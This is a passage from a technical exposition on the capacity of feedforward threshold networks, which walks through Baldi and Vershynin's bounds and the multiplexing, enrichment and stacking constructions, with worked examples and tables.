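P·(n1 + log2(e·N/P)) bits.

P is at most 2W, and the logarithm is never more than about 0.44 because each neuron has at least two parameters. The bound is therefore of order n1·W, or about n1 bits per connection. It holds for any network without loops, whether or not the neurons form layers. *Sample sizes for multiple-output threshold networks* (Shawe-Taylor and Anthony, 1991) extended it to networks with several outputs. The proof counts the joint outputs of all the neurons, including hidden ones, so the bound doesn't depend on how many of them are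 output neurons.

| Network | Baum and Haussler's bound | Bound with bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| A(100, 100, 100, 1) | about 1,924,000 bits | 2,010,000 bits |
| A(100, 10, 100, 1) | about 215,000 bits | 111,000 bits |
| A(100, 10, 100, 100, 1) | about 1,177,000 bits | 211,000 bits |

Without a bottleneck, the older bound is slightly lower, but only because Baldi and Vershynin round the region bound up to n·log2|S|. With the unrounded version, their argument gives about 1,905,000 bits for the first network. With a bottleneck, the older bound is too high by a growing factor, because it treats each neuron as if all 2^n1 inputs could still reach it as different patterns.

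Kimura also measured a network's memory by the logarithm of the number of functions it can compute. He showed that k threshold neurons with n network inputs have a capacity of at most k·(n² + k²) bits. This bound depends only on the number of neurons and inputs, so it is much looser for layered networks. It gives about 10.1 million bits for A(100, 100, 100, 1) and 2.5 million for A(100, 10, 100, 1).

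### Sets on which a neuron can do little

All these upper bounds use only the number of patterns that reach a neuron. But the number of functions the neuron can compute also depends on how those patterns are arranged, and for some arrangements it could be far smaller than the bound allows. To judge how tight the upper bound is, we need to know how small C(S) can be for a set S of a given size.

If S can be any finite set of points in space, its capacity C(S) can be very small. Points on a line allow only 2|S| threshold functions, because a neuron can cut the line at just one place. This gives C(S) = 1 + log2|S|, or 21 bits for 2^20 points. No set of the same size has a smaller capacity, because any finite set can be projected onto a line in a direction that keeps its points distinct, and a neuron in the original space can reproduce every cut of that line.

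Patterns inside a threshold network are corners of a cube, and no line contains more than two of those. Baldi and Vershynin prove that every subset S of the Boolean cube satisfies

C(S) > (log2|S|)²/16.

This improves on 1 + log2|S| once S has more than 2^17 points, or about 131,000.

### The slicing argument

The proof generalises the earlier argument from opposite faces of the cube. Write T(S) for the number of threshold functions on S. Choose a coordinate on which the points of S don't all agree, and let A contain the points where it is 0 and B those where it is 1. As with the two faces, the weight of this coordinate gives the neuron a free bias on B, so each threshold function on A can be combined with at least |B| + 1 functions on B. Hence

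T(S) ≥ T(A)·(|B| + 1).

The same inequality holds with A and B exchanged, so we can always keep the larger part and use the smaller one for the factor. Now split the larger part again on some other coordinate, and continue until a single point is left, on which there are two functions. If the smaller parts along the way are V1, ..., VK, then

T(S) ≥ 2·(|V1| + 1)·(|V2| + 1)·...·(|VK| + 1).

In one extreme case, the full cube with n inputs, every split is even and the smaller parts have 2^(n−1), 2^(n−2), ..., 1 points, which gives the familiar n(n−1)/2 bits. At the other extreme, S consists of the N strings of length N that contain a single 1. Every split then removes just one string, so there are N − 1 splits, each contributing a factor of two. The product is 2^N, so a neuron can produce every labelling of S.

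In general, either there are many splits or some of the smaller parts are large, and both cases give enough functions. Let s = log2|S|. For s ≤ 16, the bound of 1 + s bits is enough. For larger s, we stop splitting once the part we keep has at most 2^(s/2) points, and let k be the number of splits made.

If k is at least s²/16, the result follows at once, because each split contributes at least one bit. (Baldi and Vershynin's proof has k² here, which is a misprint.)

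If k is smaller, the kept part must lose points quickly. Let pi be the fraction of points that split i removes, which is at most 1/2. The split leaves a fraction 1 − pi ≥ 2^(−2pi) of the points. Since the k splits together shrink the set by a factor of at least 2^(s/2), the fractions p1, ..., pk must add up to at least s/4. Splits with pi below s/(8k) contribute at most s/8 to this sum. The remaining splits must contribute at least s/8, and each contributes at most 1/2, so there are at least s/4 of them. Each removes a fraction of at least s/(8k), which is more than 2/s, from a set of more than 2^(s/2) points. For s > 16, each therefore removes more than 2^(s/4) points, or s/4 bits, and the total exceeds s²/16 bits.

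### Products of independent sets

Slicing gives much better bounds when S has more structure. Suppose that every string in S consists of a prefix followed by a remainder, and that the possible prefixes u1, ..., uk are linearly independent vectors. The weights on the prefix add some number to the bias for each ui. Linear independence means that the neuron can choose these k numbers separately, because the equations that determine the weights always have a solution. If Vi is the set of remainders that can follow ui, then

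T(S) ≥ T(V1)·(|V2| + 1)·...·(|Vk| + 1).

In a product set, every prefix in a set U can precede every remainder in a set V. The inequality then gives

C(S) ≥ C(V) + (|U| − 1)·log2|V|.

Repeating this for strings made of p blocks, each chosen freely from the same independent set U, gives

C(S) ≥ C(U) + (p(p−1)/2)·(|U| − 1)·log2|U|.

Baldi and Vershynin simplify the right-hand side to p²·|U|·log2|U|/8, which is smaller but easier to use.

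For example, let U be the 16 strings of length 16 that contain a single 1. Joining five such blocks gives a set of 16^5 = 2^20 strings of 80 bits. A neuron can produce every labelling of U, so C(U) = 16, and the bound for the whole set is 16 + 10·15·4 = 616 bits.

A subcube of the same size provides a comparison. It consists of the 2^20 strings of 80 bits whose last 60 bits are all 0. The weights on those 60 bits have no effect, so a neuron can compute only as many functions on this set as a neuron with 20 inputs can on its full cube. In general, a subcube with k free bits has C(S) = C(k, 1) ≤ k² = (log2|S|)². The lower bound of (log2|S|)²/16 is therefore tight up to a factor of 16. The formula that Xie proved implies that C(S)/k² approaches 1 for these subcubes as k grows. The constant 1/16 might be improved, but it cannot exceed 1 in a lower bound that depends only on the number of points.

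| Set of 2^20 points in 80 dimensions | C(S) in bits |
|---|---|
| Points on a line (not corners of the cube) | 21 |
| Any subset of the Boolean cube | more than 25 |
| Subcube with 20 free bits | between 198 and 340 |
| Five blocks with a single 1 each | at least 616 |
| Any set | at most 1,211 |

Baldi and Vershynin also have a lower bound for whole networks whose inputs come from a subset S of the cube. It uses the classical Sauer–Shelah lemma, by which every large enough S contains all 2^d combinations of bits on some d coordinates. The network can ignore its other inputs, so it can compute at least as many functions on S as A(d, n2, ..., nL) can on its full cube. The guaranteed d is at least of order s/log2(e·n1/s), where s = log2|S|, and the logarithm can make this much smaller than s. For 2^20 strings of 80 bits, the lemma guarantees only four such coordinates. It is an open question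 whether a better argument could remove this logarithmic loss.

### Why this is not enough for deep networks

The network A(20, 80, p, 1) shows the difficulty. Its first hidden layer turns the 2^20 inputs into strings of 80 bits, and the upper bound allows each of the p neurons in the second hidden layer 20·80 = 1,600 bits of capacity. The theorem for arbitrary subsets of the cube guarantees only 25 bits, even if all the strings are different. A sharper theorem of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the first hidden layer might copy the inputs to 20 of its neurons and keep the other 60 at 0, which would leave each neuron in the second hidden layer with at most 340 bits.

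More generally, with n inputs and a first hidden layer of m > n neurons, the upper bound allows each neuron in the next layer n·m bits, while a copied cube allows at most n². The gap grows with m/n. A proof of a matching lower bound therefore requires first-layer weights that arrange the patterns so that the next layer can compute more functions than it could on a copied cube. In this example, the first hidden layer could produce the five blocks above from the 20 input bits. Each block would encode four of the bits, with each of its 16 neurons detecting one of the 16 possible four-bit strings. The proof also requires an output neuron that preserves the differences between the functions that the second hidden layer computes.

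## Networks with one hidden layer

The hidden layer of A(n, m, 1) can compute 2^(m·C(n, 1)) different maps, or roughly 2^(n²m), but many of them can yield the same function once the output neuron is applied. For example, swapping two hidden neurons changes the map, but swapping their output weights as well leaves the network's function unchanged.

Without a way to control this merging, only weak lower bounds are available. In 2018, Baldi and Vershynin gave the easy lower bound C(n, 1), the capacity of a single neuron, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about m.

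On a small set of inputs, combining the hidden neurons' outputs into one can lose most of the capacity. For example, on a set of 16 points, a network with one output can compute at most 2^16 functions, so its capacity is at most 16 bits, however many hidden neurons it has. Each hidden neuron can compute at least 32 threshold functions on the same points, so a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has a capacity of at least 5,000 bits. Baldi and Vershynin proved that, for m hidden neurons, adding log2 m input bits, rounded up, is enough to prevent this loss. With 1,000 hidden neurons, ten extra bits raise the capacity of the one-output network from at most 16 bits to at least 5,000.

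### Multiplexing

The proof borrows an idea from signal processing called multiplexing, which means sending several signals through one channel. Let q be log2 m rounded up. Use q of the n inputs as a selector and the other n − q as data, and assign a different selector pattern to each hidden neuron. The construction then has three steps:

1. Choose any m threshold functions f1, ..., fm of the data bits.
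2. Give hidden neuron i weights that make it output fi of the data when the selector shows pattern i, and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the output neuron compute the OR of the hidden neurons.

When the selector shows pattern i, every hidden neuron except neuron i outputs 0, so the network outputs fi. Anyone who can choose the inputs and see the output can recover f1 by holding the selector at pattern 1 and trying all the data inputs, and can recover the other functions in the same way. Different lists f1, ..., fm therefore always give different network functions. Each function in the list can be any of the threshold functions of n − q bits, so

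C(n, m, 1) ≥ m·C(n − q, 1).

The smallest example is A(2, 2, 1), with one selector bit y and one data bit x. A neuron can compute all four functions of a single bit: 0, 1, x and NOT x. Choosing one of these independently for each value of y gives 4·4 = 16 network functions, which is every Boolean function of two bits. XOR, for example, is x when y = 0 and NOT x when y = 1.

### Adding the selector to a neuron

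Step 2 requires one neuron to compute fi and check the selector at the same time. Suppose that fi is 1 when s(x) ≥ 0, where s(x) is a weighted sum of the data bits plus a bias. Let d(y) be the number of selector bits that differ from pattern i, and let P be a positive number larger than every value of s(x). Hidden neuron i outputs 1 if

s(x) − P·d(y) ≥ 0.

If the selector bits match pattern i, then d(y) = 0 and the neuron computes fi. If any selector bit differs, the left-hand side is at most s(x) − P, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0.

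This is still a threshold neuron, because d(y) is a weighted sum plus a constant. A bit that should be 0 adds yj to d(y), and a bit that should be 1 adds 1 − yj. For the pattern (1, 0), the selector's contribution is P·y1 − P·y2 − P.

*The Quarks of Attention* (2022) uses weights of this kind and treats multiplexing as a simple form of attention, since some inputs determine which hidden neuron affects the output. The original weights of Baldi and Vershynin scale down the data part instead of scaling up the selector part. Their formula has a misprint. It subtracts the length of the pattern instead of the number of 1s in it, so a neuron whose pattern contains a 0 would never output 1.

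*The Quarks of Attention* proves that for any fixed Boolean output function that depends on all k hidden neurons, the network can compute between T(n − k + 1)^k and T(n)^k functions, where T(n) is the number of threshold functions of n bits. The output function can therefore be something other than OR, even XOR, which no threshold neuron can compute. For two hidden neurons, AND, OR and XOR all give a capacity of 2n²(1 + o(1)) bits.

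The proof of this more general result uses k − 1 selector bits, which are either all 0s or contain a single 1, giving k patterns. A hidden neuron's bias and selector weights can be chosen to set its effective bias separately for each pattern. The neuron can therefore compute its own function on one pattern and output a constant on each of the others, either 0 or 1 as the output function requires. This takes more selector bits than OR does, but their number is still negligible relative to n when k is fixed and n is large.

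### The leading constant

For n and m of at least four, the upper bound from counting patterns is n²m + min(n, m)·m bits. The second term, which comes from the output neuron, is at most 1/n of the first. In the lower bound, each hidden neuron contributes C(n − q, 1) bits, which is (n − q)² to leading order by Zuev's theorem. The lower bound is therefore about (1 − q/n)² times n²m.

If log2 m is small compared with n, this factor approaches 1, so the two bounds agree to leading order:

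C(n, m, 1) = n²m·(1 + o(1)).

Baldi and Vershynin thus determined even the leading constant, 1, which their general formula leaves open.

The condition on m is mild, since it allows the hidden layer to grow faster than any power of n. With 10,000 inputs, a 100-bit selector could select among 2^100 hidden neurons, and the lower bound would still be about 98% of n²m.

### Ten inputs and four hidden neurons

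For small networks, the bounds are much further apart. In A(10, 4, 1), two selector bits distinguish the four hidden neurons and leave eight data bits. A neuron with eight inputs has a capacity of about 44.0 bits, so

C(10, 4, 1) ≥ 4·C(8, 1) ≈ 176 bits.

The upper bound is 10²·4 + 4·4 = 416 bits. The gap of 240 bits has three sources:

- *The upper bound overstates what the neurons can compute.* This accounts for about 117 bits. Rounding is responsible for 89 of them: the unrounded region bound gives 79.1 bits per hidden neuron instead of 100, and the output neuron has a capacity of 10.9 bits instead of 16. The other 28 or so arise because even the unrounded region bound is too high for a neuron with ten inputs. The trend in the exact counts suggests a capacity of about 72 bits.
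- *The selector uses up two inputs.* Each hidden neuron contributes only 44 bits to the lower bound, instead of about 72. Over four neurons, this costs about 112 bits.
- *The output neuron is always an OR in the lower bound.* This leaves out the 10.9 bits that its own weights could add at most.

Reordering the four hidden neurons or negating any of them gives up to 4!·2^4 = 384 versions of the same hidden layer. The output neuron can compensate for all these changes, so counting only one version lowers the upper bound by a further 8.6 bits. Together with the unrounded region bound, this reduces the upper bound from 416 bits to about 319.

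The functions that A(3, 2, 1) can compute are few enough to count by hand. Multiplexing gives a lower bound of 14² = 196, but the network can compute 254 of the 256 Boolean functions of three bits. The exceptions are parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and its negation. To compute either of them, two planes would have to cut off four corners of the cube while leaving the other four together. But each plane can cut off only one corner, because the line segment between any two of the corners to be cut off crosses a segment between two of the other four.

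### When the hidden layer is exponentially wide

The formula n²m fails when m is larger than 2^n/n², because it then exceeds 2^n bits, the maximum capacity of a network with n inputs and one output. With ten inputs, the maximum is 1,024 bits, but the formula gives 1,100 bits for 11 hidden neurons.

| Hidden neurons m | Data bits left | Lower bound from multiplexing (bits) | n²m |
|---|---|---|---|
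| 2 | 9 | 114 | 200 |
| 4 | 8 | 176 | 400 |
| 8 | 7 | 264 | 800 |
| 16 | 6 | 381 | 1,600 |
| 32 | 5 | 529 | 3,200 |
| 64 | 4 | 696 | 6,400 |
| 128 | 3 | 858 | 12,800 |
| 256 | 2 | 975 | 25,600 |
| 512 | 1 | 1,024 | 51,200 |

Each time the hidden layer doubles, the selector uses one more input, which leaves fewer functions available to each hidden neuron. Each neuron's contribution falls from 57 bits in the first row to 2 bits in the last, where the lower bound reaches the limit and the network can compute every Boolean function of ten bits.

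For large n, the loss from using inputs as selector bits is gradual at first. If m = 2^(n/2), half of the inputs are selector bits and the lower bound is about a quarter of n²m. Baldi and Vershynin state that the capacity is n²m up to a constant factor as long as n is at least 1.1 times log2 m, rounded up. At the smallest n this condition allows, ten elevenths of the inputs are selector bits, and multiplexing guarantees only about 1/121 of n²m. The true capacity could be much higher, because the upper bound is still close to n²m there.

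### The terms after n²m

Baldi and Vershynin asked in 2019 whether the factor 1 + o(1) could be made more precise, as Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi had done for a single neuron. Combining multiplexing with the formula Xie proved in 2026 gives a partial answer. The following derivation is not in either paper.

Suppose that m is fixed and n grows. Apart from errors that vanish as n grows, the capacity of A(n, m, 1) is at least

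m·[(n − q)² − log2((n − q)!) + 1]

and at most

m·[n² − log2(n!) + 1] + C(m, 1).

Both expressions equal m·(n² − n·log2 n) plus a term of order n, so

C(n, m, 1) = m·(n² − n·log2 n) + O(n).

The second term is therefore also known. The 1995 bound of Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi is already enough to prove this, and *The Quarks of Attention* notes that it refines the estimate for two neurons. Xie's formula leaves almost no uncertainty about single neurons, so for large n nearly all of the remaining gap, which is about 2qn bits per hidden neuron, comes from the selector.

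With 1,000 inputs and four hidden neurons, the two expressions give about 3.950 million and 3.966 million bits, a difference of 0.4%. The expressions are not reliable for small networks, so the lower bound for A(10, 4, 1) has to use the exact count for eight inputs.

If m grows with n, even the second term is uncertain. For m = n, the selector needs about log2 n bits, and the bounds show only that each hidden neuron contributes n² − c·n·log2 n bits to leading order, for some c between 1 and 3. A more accurate count for single neurons would not narrow this range. Narrowing it would require a construction that uses fewer inputs for the selector, or a direct proof that the output neuron merges few of the hidden layer's maps.

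A result for a different set of inputs suggests that merging may reduce the number of functions only slightly. Zamaraeva and Žunić (2020), in *Asymptotics of the number of 2-threshold functions*, counted the functions that are the AND of two threshold functions on a rectangular grid of N points in the plane, and found about 25/(12π⁴)·N⁴, or 0.021·N⁴. The region bound allows about N² threshold functions on the grid, which form about N⁴/2 unordered pairs. Merging therefore reduces the number of functions by a factor of at most about 23, or less than five bits, however large the grid is. On the Boolean cube, by contrast, the upper and lower bounds for two hidden neurons differ by about 4n bits.

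## Networks with two or more hidden layers

For networks with two hidden layers, Baldi and Vershynin proved that, up to a constant factor,

C(n, m, p, 1) ≈ n²m + min(n, m)·m·p.

The bounds hold when n is at least 3·log2 m and n and m are both at least 3·log2 p, with each logarithm rounded up. The upper bound comes from counting patterns. This count also includes a term for the output neuron, but that term is never larger than min(n, m)·m·p, so the formula can omit it. The lower bound requires networks that compute this many functions.

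### How far copying goes

The term n²m follows easily from the multiplexing construction for A(n, m, 1). One neuron in the second hidden layer computes the construction's final OR, and the output neuron copies it, so the network can compute every function that the construction gives.

If m is at most n, the other term equals m²p. The first hidden layer can then copy m of the inputs, so that the rest of the network works as A(m, p, 1), whose capacity is m²p up to a constant factor. The capacity of the whole network is therefore at least a constant times the larger of the two terms, and the larger term is at least half of their sum.

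If m is larger than n, the other term becomes n·m·p. Copying is then not enough, because a neuron that reads a copied cube still has a capacity of at most n² bits. Multiplexing can't make up the difference, because it carries the functions of p neurons to the output intact but does not increase the number of functions each neuron can compute.

With 64 inputs and 256 neurons in each hidden layer, multiplexing can get at most 64²·256 bits, or about 1.05 million, from either hidden layer, while the term n·m·p is 4.19 million. This shortfall matters only if p is also larger than n, since otherwise n·m·p is no larger than n²m.

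### Enrichment

For the capacity to reach n·m·p, the first hidden layer must rearrange the 2^n inputs so that a single neuron can split them in about 2^(nm) ways. Baldi and Vershynin call this enrichment. They divide the input into blocks of k bits and give each block 2^k hidden neurons, one for each k-bit string. Each neuron outputs 1 when its block matches its string and 0 otherwise.

One threshold neuron is enough for such a test. To detect the string 1010 in the first block, for example, it can check whether

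x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 − 1.5 ≥ 0,

with a weight of zero on every other block. With k = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Different inputs still produce different patterns, so there are exactly as many patterns as before. They are just spread out over more dimensions.

In the next layer, a neuron that receives four copied bits has one weight for each, so the block can only add a1·x1 + a2·x2 + a3·x3 + a4·x4 to the neuron's weighted sum. If the neuron receives the 16 indicator bits instead, exactly one of them is 1, and the block adds the weight of that bit. Since these 16 weights can be chosen independently, the block's contribution can be any function of the four original bits.

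Such a neuron can compute the XOR of two bits in the same block, which no neuron can compute directly from the original inputs. It can compute all 65,536 Boolean functions of a four-bit block, while a neuron that receives copies of the four bits can compute only 1,882. It can also still compute every threshold function of the original inputs, because each original bit is the sum of the eight indicator bits whose strings have a 1 in that position.

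### Sixty-four inputs and 256 hidden neurons

Take n = 64 and k = 4. There are 16 blocks with 16 indicator bits each, so the first hidden layer has m = 256 neurons. The patterns form a product set like the earlier one made of five blocks with a single 1 each. With 16 such blocks, the bound for product sets guarantees a neuron in the next layer

16 + (16·15/2)·15·4 = 7,216 bits.

On the original cube, a neuron's capacity is at most 64² = 4,096 bits, and Xie's formula gives about 3,801. The enriched patterns therefore allow at least 2^3415 times as many functions, although there are no more of these patterns than original inputs. The slicing argument gives a lower bound of only 2,016 bits for the original cube, so enrichment multiplies the capacity by about 3.6 when we compare the lower bounds from this argument.

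A neuron that reads 2^64 patterns of 256 bits has a capacity of at most 64·256 = 16,384 bits. The enriched patterns cannot quite reach this bound because one weight in each block is redundant. Exactly one indicator bit per block is 1, so subtracting the same number from all 16 of the block's weights and adding it to the bias leaves the neuron's output unchanged. With the remaining 240 weights, the unrounded region bound is about 13,800 bits, and the guaranteed 7,216 bits are just over half of that.

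Longer blocks need more neurons and give each neuron in the next layer a larger capacity:

| Block length k | Neurons m in the first hidden layer | Guaranteed capacity of a neuron in the next layer (bits) | Upper bound n·m (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs copied | 64 | 2,016 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 128 | 2,980 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 256 | 7,216 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 57,376 | 131,072 |
| 16 | 262,144 | 6,356,896 | 16,777,216 |

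The guaranteed share of n·m is close to one half when there are many blocks and each is long. Most of the missing half comes from slicing, since slicing loses the same factor on the original cube.

Blocks can also be too long. If the whole input were a single block, the first hidden layer would need 2^n neurons, and a neuron in the next layer could produce every labelling of the patterns. The capacity would then be 2^n bits, the maximum for any set of 2^n points, but only 1/n of n·m. Baldi and Vershynin state their enrichment theorem for m between n and 2^(n/2), so the input can be split into at least two blocks.

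Layer sizes rarely divide into blocks as evenly as 64 and 256 do. With 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, 90 of the inputs can be split into 15 blocks of six bits, which take up 960 neurons. Ten more neurons copy the remaining inputs, and the last 30 stay at 0. This gives each neuron in the next layer a capacity of at least 39,754 bits, compared with at most 10,000 if the hidden layer only copied the inputs and an upper bound of 100,000.

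The general proof rounds more coarsely and guarantees n·m/128 bits for every combination of sizes with m ≥ 4n. When m is between n and 4n, the layer can copy the inputs, because n² is then at least n·m/4.

The region bound limits the capacity of a subset S of the m-dimensional Boolean cube to at most m·log2|S|. Enriched sets come within a constant factor of this bound for almost any number of points, so no upper bound that depends only on m and |S| can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

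### Adding the selector

The first hidden layer copies the selector bits and enriches the remaining inputs, which increases the number of functions each neuron in the second hidden layer can compute. Multiplexing then uses the selector bits to choose which of the p functions the network outputs.

In the example, 256 neurons in the second hidden layer require eight selector bits, which gives the network A(72, 264, 256, 1). Its capacity is at least 256·7,216 bits, or about 1.85 million, and at most 6.25 million. If the first hidden layer merely copied the 64 data bits, the same construction would give a lower bound of about 973,000 bits.

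The enriching layer's weights are fixed in this construction, so the count does not include functions obtained by varying them. The term n²m comes from a different way of using the same network, and the proof uses whichever of the two gives the larger count. The larger of two terms is at least half their sum, so this loses at most a factor of two compared with the sum.

### Stacking

The same approach gives any single term of the general formula. The network copies inputs forward to the layers in that term, as many as fit through the narrowest layer on the way, and uses those layers for enrichment and multiplexing. But the formula for L layers has L−1 terms, and the largest may be only a fraction 1/(L−1) of the sum. For a network with 101 layers of equal width, the result would fall short of the sum by a factor of about 100. To reach the sum, the network has to use all its layers at once,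 and Baldi and Vershynin do this with a construction they call stacking.

A simplified version of the idea, which is not in their paper, has n neurons in the input layer and in each of the H hidden layers. In each hidden layer, two thirds of the neurons copy data and selector bits from the layer below. Almost all the others have their own selector codes. Each computes a threshold function of the data when the selector bits match its code, and outputs 0 otherwise. One neuron per layer collects results by taking the OR of the previous layer's computing neurons and its collecting neuron.

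Each code now belongs to one computing neuron. When the selector is set to that code, the collecting neurons pass that neuron's value to the output. As in a single multiplexed layer, different choices of the computing neurons' functions give different network functions, so the capacities of these neurons add up across all the layers.

If log2(H·n) is small compared with n, the selector takes up a negligible share of the inputs. Each of the roughly n/3 computing neurons in a layer then has a capacity of about (2n/3)² bits, so the network has at least about

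H·(n/3)·(2n/3)² = (4/27)·H·n³ bits.

The upper bound is about H·n³, and the fraction 4/27 stays the same at any depth. This construction works best when two thirds of the neurons copy and the rest compute. Fewer copying neurons would give each computing neuron too few inputs, and more would leave too few computing neurons.

In a network with 900 inputs and 100 hidden layers of 900 neurons each, each layer can have 600 copying neurons, 299 computing neurons and one collecting neuron. Fifteen of the copied bits form the selector. By Xie's formula, the capacity is at least about 10.1 billion bits. The upper bound is 72.9 billion, and the largest single term of the formula is only 729 million.

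Networks with unequal widths need more elaborate modules, because enrichment takes up a layer of its own. Write rk for the smallest of n1, ..., nk. Baldi and Vershynin build a module A(rk, n(k+1), n(k+2), 1) for each k from 1 to L−3. It reads its inputs from layer k, uses the next two layers as its hidden layers, and produces its output in layer k+3. A new module starts at every layer, so with three modules the schedule looks like this:

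| Layer | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Collected results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs | | | |
| 2 | First hidden layer | Inputs | | |
| 3 | Second hidden layer | First hidden layer | Inputs | |
| 4 | Output | Second hidden layer | First hidden layer | |
| 5 | | Output | Second hidden layer | Copy of module 1's output |
| 6 | | | Output | OR of modules 1 and 2 |
| 7 | | | | OR of all three |

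Each module has its own selector code and outputs 0 when the selector is set to another module's code, so the capacity of the whole network is again at least the sum of the capacities of its modules.

The two-hidden-layer bound then supplies the terms of the formula. Up to a constant factor, module k contributes at least

r(k+1)·n(k+1)·n(k+2) bits,

which is exactly the formula's term for the connections between layers k+1 and k+2. The first module also contributes n1²·n2. Only the term for the connections into the last layer is missing. A separate construction of the copying kind reaches it, and taking the better of the two constructions again costs at most a factor of two.

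Stacking modules makes each layer at most six times as wide as a module's layer, regardless of the number of modules. Each layer contains the inputs to one module, the first hidden layer of another and the second hidden layer of a third, plus copies of the selector bits and two neurons that collect the results.

To fit the stack into a given network, Baldi and Vershynin therefore divide the widths by six. The formula is cubic in the widths, so this reduces its value by a factor of about 6³ = 216, regardless of depth. If the layers are wide enough for the selector to be negligible, dividing by a little over three is enough, and the factor is closer to 27.

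### The capacity theorem

With stacking in place, Baldi and Vershynin could prove the lower half of the general formula for every depth. For L ≥ 2, the capacity C(n1, ..., nL) is at least a fixed constant times the sum of min(n1, ..., nk)·nk·n(k+1) over k from 1 to L−1, provided that

nj > 18·log2(L·nk) for every layer j and every later layer k.

The theorem doesn't give the value of the constant. The number 18 comes from the construction, because the two-hidden-layer bound requires widths of three times a logarithm and stacking multiplies them by six.

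For L = 4 and layers of equal width, the condition requires at least 170 neurons per layer. This minimum grows very slowly with depth, to 197 neurons for ten layers and 330 for a thousand. The conditions of the theorem for two hidden layers are much easier to meet, and A(n, n, n, 1) satisfies them for every n ≥ 12.

The theorem also shows that a network can pass many outputs through a single neuron without losing much capacity. Adding one output neuron to A(n1, ..., nL) adds the term min(n1, ..., nL)·nL to the formula, which is never larger than the preceding term, min(n1, ..., n(L−1))·n(L−1)·nL. If the longer network also meets the theorem's condition, the two capacities differ by at most a constant factor. Without such a condition the loss can be severe, as it is for a large hidden layer on a set of only 16 inputs.

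### Why very narrow layers are excluded

The formula needs some condition of this kind because a network with n1 inputs and one output can compute at most 2^(2^n1) functions, which limits its capacity to 2^n1 bits. For A(10, 10, 10, 1), the formula gives 2,100 bits, but the limit is 1,024. Every further hidden layer of ten neurons would add another 1,000 bits to the formula's value without raising the limit.

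Baldi and Vershynin turn this into a general requirement. Each term of the formula is at least the number of neurons in the layer it leads into, so the sum is at least n2 + ... + nL. The formula can hold only if 2^n1 is at least a constant times this number. When the layers after the input have similar widths, n1 must therefore be at least about log2(L·nk). This is the theorem's condition on the input layer, apart from the factor of 18.

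Hidden layers need a similar condition. If we insert more layers of 100 neurons before the output of A(100, 10, 100, 1), each adds 100,000 bits to the capacity given by the formula. But all the layers after the ten-neuron layer can together add only 1,024 bits, so the true capacity never exceeds 101,024 bits.

Baldi and Vershynin sketch a version of the condition that is weaker near the output. It only requires nj to be at least a constant times log2((L − k + 1)·nk), for j ≤ k. The factor L − k + 1 is small for layers near the output, so these layers can be much narrower in a very deep network.

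The relaxed version works because modules near the output only need to be distinguished from one another. Suppose the modules are numbered in binary, counting down towards the output. In the half of the network nearest the output, all the numbers begin with 0, so the network can stop copying the first selector bit at the halfway point. In the last quarter, they begin with 00, so it can stop copying the second bit as well.

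The sketch has a gap. With seven modules numbered from 111 down to 001, module 1 has the code 111 and module 5 has the code 011. If the network just drops the first bit, the selector 111 switches on both modules, and the OR mixes their functions. To fix this, the neurons that copy the remaining selector bits can output 0 whenever the dropped bit is 1. All the later modules then stay off, because no module has a code of only zeros. Each copying neuron can do this itself, because "this bit is 1 and the dropped bit is 0" is a threshold function.

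### The leading constant

Baldi and Vershynin asked in 2019 whether the formula is asymptotically exact, meaning that the ratio of the capacity to the sum tends to 1 as the layers grow. They had proved this only for networks with one hidden layer, and the question still appears to be open for deeper ones. Vershynin restated the formula in 2020 with an unspecified constant factor, and Xie's 2026 result sharpens the count only for a single neuron, where the leading term was already known.

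Some cases with two hidden layers follow from the result for one. If p and log2 m are both much smaller than n, then n²m dominates the upper bound, and multiplexing the first hidden layer matches it. If m is at most n and m·p is much larger than n², then m²p dominates, and copying m inputs and multiplexing the second hidden layer matches it, as long as log2 p is much smaller than m. The leading constant is 1 in both cases.

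When both hidden layers matter, the known constructions fall short of the upper bound. For A(n, n, n, 1), the bound is about 2n³ bits, but multiplexing either hidden layer gives only about n³. A construction that reached 2n³ would have to use almost all the freedom of both layers, so the first hidden layer would need to compute many different functions and still give the second a rich set of patterns for every choice of those functions. The upper bound may also be too high, because different pairs of hidden layers often produce the same function.

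For m and p much larger than n, the term n·m·p dominates, and fixing the weights of the first hidden layer reduces the capacity only slightly. The main loss is then the factor of about two from slicing on the enriched patterns. On the original cube, Zuev removed the same factor in 1989 with Odlyzko's theorem on the spans of random sign vectors. A similar theorem for enriched patterns might remove it here. It would have to show that the span of a random selection of them, nearly as many as there are dimensions, rarely contains any others.

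### Enrichment for arbitrary input sets

The other open question concerns networks whose inputs come from a subset S of the Boolean cube. Baldi and Vershynin ask whether a layer of m threshold neurons can always map S to a set of equally many patterns whose capacity is about m·log2|S|. Their construction doesn't work for every S, because it requires every string in one block to occur together with every string in the others, and an arbitrary set may contain only a few of these combinations.

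A positive answer could remove the logarithmic loss in the lower bound for whole networks on restricted inputs. Baldi and Vershynin considered repeating the proof of the main theorem with S in place of the cube, using their bound of (log2|S|)²/16 for single neurons. The obstacle they identify is the lack of an enrichment theorem for general sets. Any such theorem would need an upper limit on m, because a set's capacity cannot exceed its number of points.

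The answer is no if S may contain arbitrary real vectors. As Vershynin points out, a layer of m threshold neurons can turn a line into at most m+1 patterns, because each neuron cuts the line in at most one place. Keeping 2^20 points on a line distinct would thus take more than a million neurons. For real-valued data, Vershynin therefore requires the points to be a minimum distance apart, and enriches them with random weights instead of blocks.

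## What the bounds say about depth, width and size

Bounds for networks of every depth let us compare how many functions different shapes can compute at the same size. Which shape can compute the most depends on whether size means connections or neurons, and on whether the number of inputs is fixed.

### A fixed number of connections

The capacity formula counts at most n1 bits per connection, so if every layer before the output has at least four neurons,

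C(n1, ..., nL) ≤ n1·W.

If no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the formula gives exactly n1·W. Baldi and Vershynin conclude that all such networks, whatever their depth, have the largest possible capacity for their number of connections, up to a constant factor and provided the capacity theorem's width condition holds.

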